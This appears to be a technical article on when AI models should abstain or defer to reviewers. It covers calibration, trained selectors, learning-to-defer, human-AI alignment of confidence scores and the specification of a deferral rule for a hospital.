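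Wang and colleagues varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. On a set of very hard expert questions, ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, still answered nearly everything when the penalty was high. The researchers then decided for the models when to answer, by applying the right threshold to their stated confidence. For penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score (adjusted for the size of the penalty) rose from −0.54 to −0.09, and the other nine models' scores also rose.

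All ten still scored below the zero that a model would get by never answering. Their ECEs on these questions ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, so the right rule was being applied to confidence scores that were far too high. Wang and colleagues present their results as a gap between what models know and what they do, but poor calibration was also a large part of the problem on this test.

Moon tested the effects of the threshold and the prompt's wording separately, using 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Even when the prompt stated the probability that the model's answer was right, changing the threshold had little effect. A high abstention rate is therefore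 no evidence that a model's decisions take into account the consequences of answering or abstaining.

Stronger models may do better. Moon reports that four frontier models in an earlier study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more at higher thresholds, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than if they had never answered. For now it is safer to apply the threshold outside the model, where engineers can check it.

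### Learning which cases to defer

An outside threshold is only as good as the score it uses, and engineers can train a better score. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, collected 8,000 answers from the model Qwen3-14B to 2,000 factual questions and graded them. They used these to train a selector, a modified copy of the model that predicts from the question and the answer whether the answer is right. They compared it with the original model's own assessment of its answers, recalibrated on separate questions. Over two thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85, the results on new questions from the same dataset were as follows:

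| Score used | Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated self-assessment | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |

The selector answered more questions and made a smaller share of errors. It can use anything in the text that predicts errors. Terven and colleagues also tried to train the model itself to abstain by rewarding good decisions, but this did not consistently help.

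On a second dataset of factual questions, the selector still beat the recalibrated self-assessment but scored worse than never answering. Moon reports a similar result with a simpler method. With a threshold of 0.75, recalibrated on one set of questions and applied to another, the models answered 29% of the new questions and averaged less than 75% accuracy on them. When the two sets were swapped, the threshold was too cautious. A deferral rule that works on familiar questions can therefore give worse results than never answering when the questions are unfamiliar, and its scores don't show that this has happened.

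So far, the doctor has always been right. If the doctor is wrong on a case with probability h, deferral costs d + hL, and the hospital should defer only if

(1 − Q)L > d + hL,

where Q is the true probability that the model is right. Suppose the unusual scans are also hard for doctors, who get 40% of them wrong. With L = 14 and d = 2, acting on such a scan costs 6.44 on average and deferring it costs 2 + 5.6 = 7.6, so the hospital does better to act. A low chance that the model is right isn't a sufficient reason to defer. The reviewer also has to be better by enough to justify the cost.

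Learning-to-defer methods train a rule to make this comparison. Some predict the model's and the reviewer's chances of error separately, and defer if the model's is higher by a large enough margin. Others train the model and the rule together, so that the model can specialise in the cases it will keep. Both approaches need past cases with a reviewer's decision and the true outcome. If doctors have only reviewed cases that looked difficult, the data won't show how well they would do on the others.

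*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether low confidence identifies the cases a reviewer can fix. The reviewer was a larger language model, which received half of the questions given to a small model from the same family. Passing on the least confident half instead of a random half raised accuracy by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points on reading comprehension and by 2.5 to 5.6 points on sorting texts by topic. On difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, there was no consistent gain. The small models' confidence hardly predicted which of their errors the larger model would correct (the AUROC was 0.51). Choosing questions by confidence gave an accuracy of 20 to 25%, while a perfect choice would have given 33 to 36%, so there were plenty of errors the larger model could have corrected.

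Human reviewers can fail in the same way. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) cites a 2025 medical study by Jabbour and colleagues as showing that deferral moves errors rather than removing them.

When an agent does the task, a score on the final result comes too late if the agent has already deleted a file or sent a payment. Calibrated scores for each step also don't determine the chance that the whole task succeeds. If a task needs ten steps and each goes right 90% of the time, it succeeds 35% of the time if errors are independent and 90% of the time if they always occur together. Lin and colleagues argue that the useful quantity is how much stepping in now would improve the outcome, which is Chow's comparison applied at each step.

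### When the reviewer also has an opinion

Often the doctor sees the AI's score and combines it with their own judgement instead of taking over the case. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a sensible doctor never becomes less willing to treat because the AI's score or the doctor's own confidence rises. They proved that, for some populations, no doctor who behaves like this can make the best decisions with the AI's score, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

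Suppose 400 patients may have a disease, and treatment is the right choice if the chance of disease is above 50%. The table shows how many have it:

| AI's score | Doctor's confidence low | Doctor's confidence high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| 0.6 | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The AI is calibrated, because 80 of the 200 patients it scores at 0.4 have the disease, as do 120 of the 200 it scores at 0.6. The doctor's confidence is informative too, since the disease is more common when it is high (55%) than when it is low (45%). But when the AI's score and the doctor's confidence are both high, only 40% of patients have the disease, perhaps because the doctor and the AI are reacting to the same harmless shadow on the scan.

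The best policy is to treat the groups with 70 and 80 sick patients, which gives the right decision for 300 of the 400 patients. Under this policy, a confident doctor must treat when the AI's score is 0.4 but not when it is 0.6. A doctor who never becomes less willing to treat as the score rises makes the right decision for at most 280 patients.

Even a score that exactly equals the true probability given the AI's input, and so has no grouping loss, can mislead the doctor using it, because the doctor may know things that aren't in the input.

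Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a further requirement called human-alignment, which means that the outcome must never become less common as the AI's score and the person's confidence increase. Recalibrating the AI's score separately for each level of the doctor's confidence achieves this. In the example, the scores become 0.1 and 0.8 when the doctor's confidence is low and 0.7 and 0.4 when it is high, and the doctor can treat everyone whose score is above 0.5. The drawback is that the doctor has to record a judgement before seeing the score.

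A test of the theory used 15,063 existing predictions by 471 people, who did four tasks with an AI's help. People with the AI outperformed the AI alone only at recognising cities in photographs, which was also the task with the best alignment. That fits the theory, but the four tasks differ in many other ways.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) asked 703 people to guess the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 after seeing 21 of the cards. Participants then saw an AI's confidence and could change their guess. In three groups the AI was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers biased which cards people saw to vary how well its confidence aligned with people's own. Among people whose first guess was poor, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

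But the groups had also seen differently biased cards, so alignment wasn't the only difference between them. A fourth group allows a fairer comparison because it saw cards biased in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but with AI scores recalibrated to people's confidence. Its participants made the best final guess about 2 percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group, and the evidence was strong only for people whose first guess was already the best one. Alignment probably helps, but the gain from recalibrating was small here.

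A follow-up, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), proves that perfect alignment makes the best decision policy easier to learn. That won't help much if the person has nothing to add. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that showing people an AI's confidence could help them judge when to trust the AI, but that better joint decisions may depend on the person knowing things the AI doesn't.

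### What a safety-critical deferral rule should specify

Before a hospital lets a model act alone, it should identify the groups in which a mistake would do the most harm and set a maximum error rate for each group among the cases the model decides without deferring. For scans from old machines, the limit might be 1%.

The hospital needs enough data to support each limit, and it can count only cases the rule would keep. By the rule of three, it needs about 300 kept scans from old machines, with no errors among them, to support a limit of 1%. If the rule defers nine out of ten such scans, the hospital has to collect about 3,000 to get 300 that the rule keeps. It should also choose the threshold on a separate set of scans. If it can't collect enough scans, it can defer the whole group.

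The rule should state the losses it assumes, including the loss from reviewers' mistakes. Rough figures are often enough. In the example with a reliable doctor and a deferral loss of 2, deferring an unusual case is right whenever the loss from an error is more than 2/0.46, or about 4.3, so staff who disagree about whether a missed diagnosis should count as 20 or 200 can still agree to defer.

The hospital also has to decide how to handle inputs unlike those in the tests, such as scans from a new machine or questions in another language. The safest default is to defer them. The hospital's check will miss some of them, so reviewers should regularly examine a random sample of the cases the model did not defer. Otherwise nobody may notice the model's most confident errors, because those cases never reach a doctor.

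Suppose the doctors have time to review only 100 of the 1,000 cases in the example with error costs of 5 and 50. If the hospital sends them 100 of the unusual cases, it loses 2,540. If it ranks cases by confidence alone, it has to pick 100 at random because the scores are all equal, and it loses about 4,376 on average.

Ranking by confidence can also divide reviewers' time unevenly. In Hossen and colleagues' tests with four languages, the share of questions passed to the larger model differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. Giving each language the same share caused little loss of accuracy. Equal shares make less sense when mistakes do far more harm in one group than in another, so a hospital may want to reserve some reviewer time for its high-stakes groups.

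Finally, the rule has to specify what happens when the reviewers can't take any more cases. The extra cases can wait or go to another hospital. If the model acts on them instead, the limits on its error rate no longer apply. This is most likely to happen when a new machine or disease suddenly produces many cases that the model should defer.
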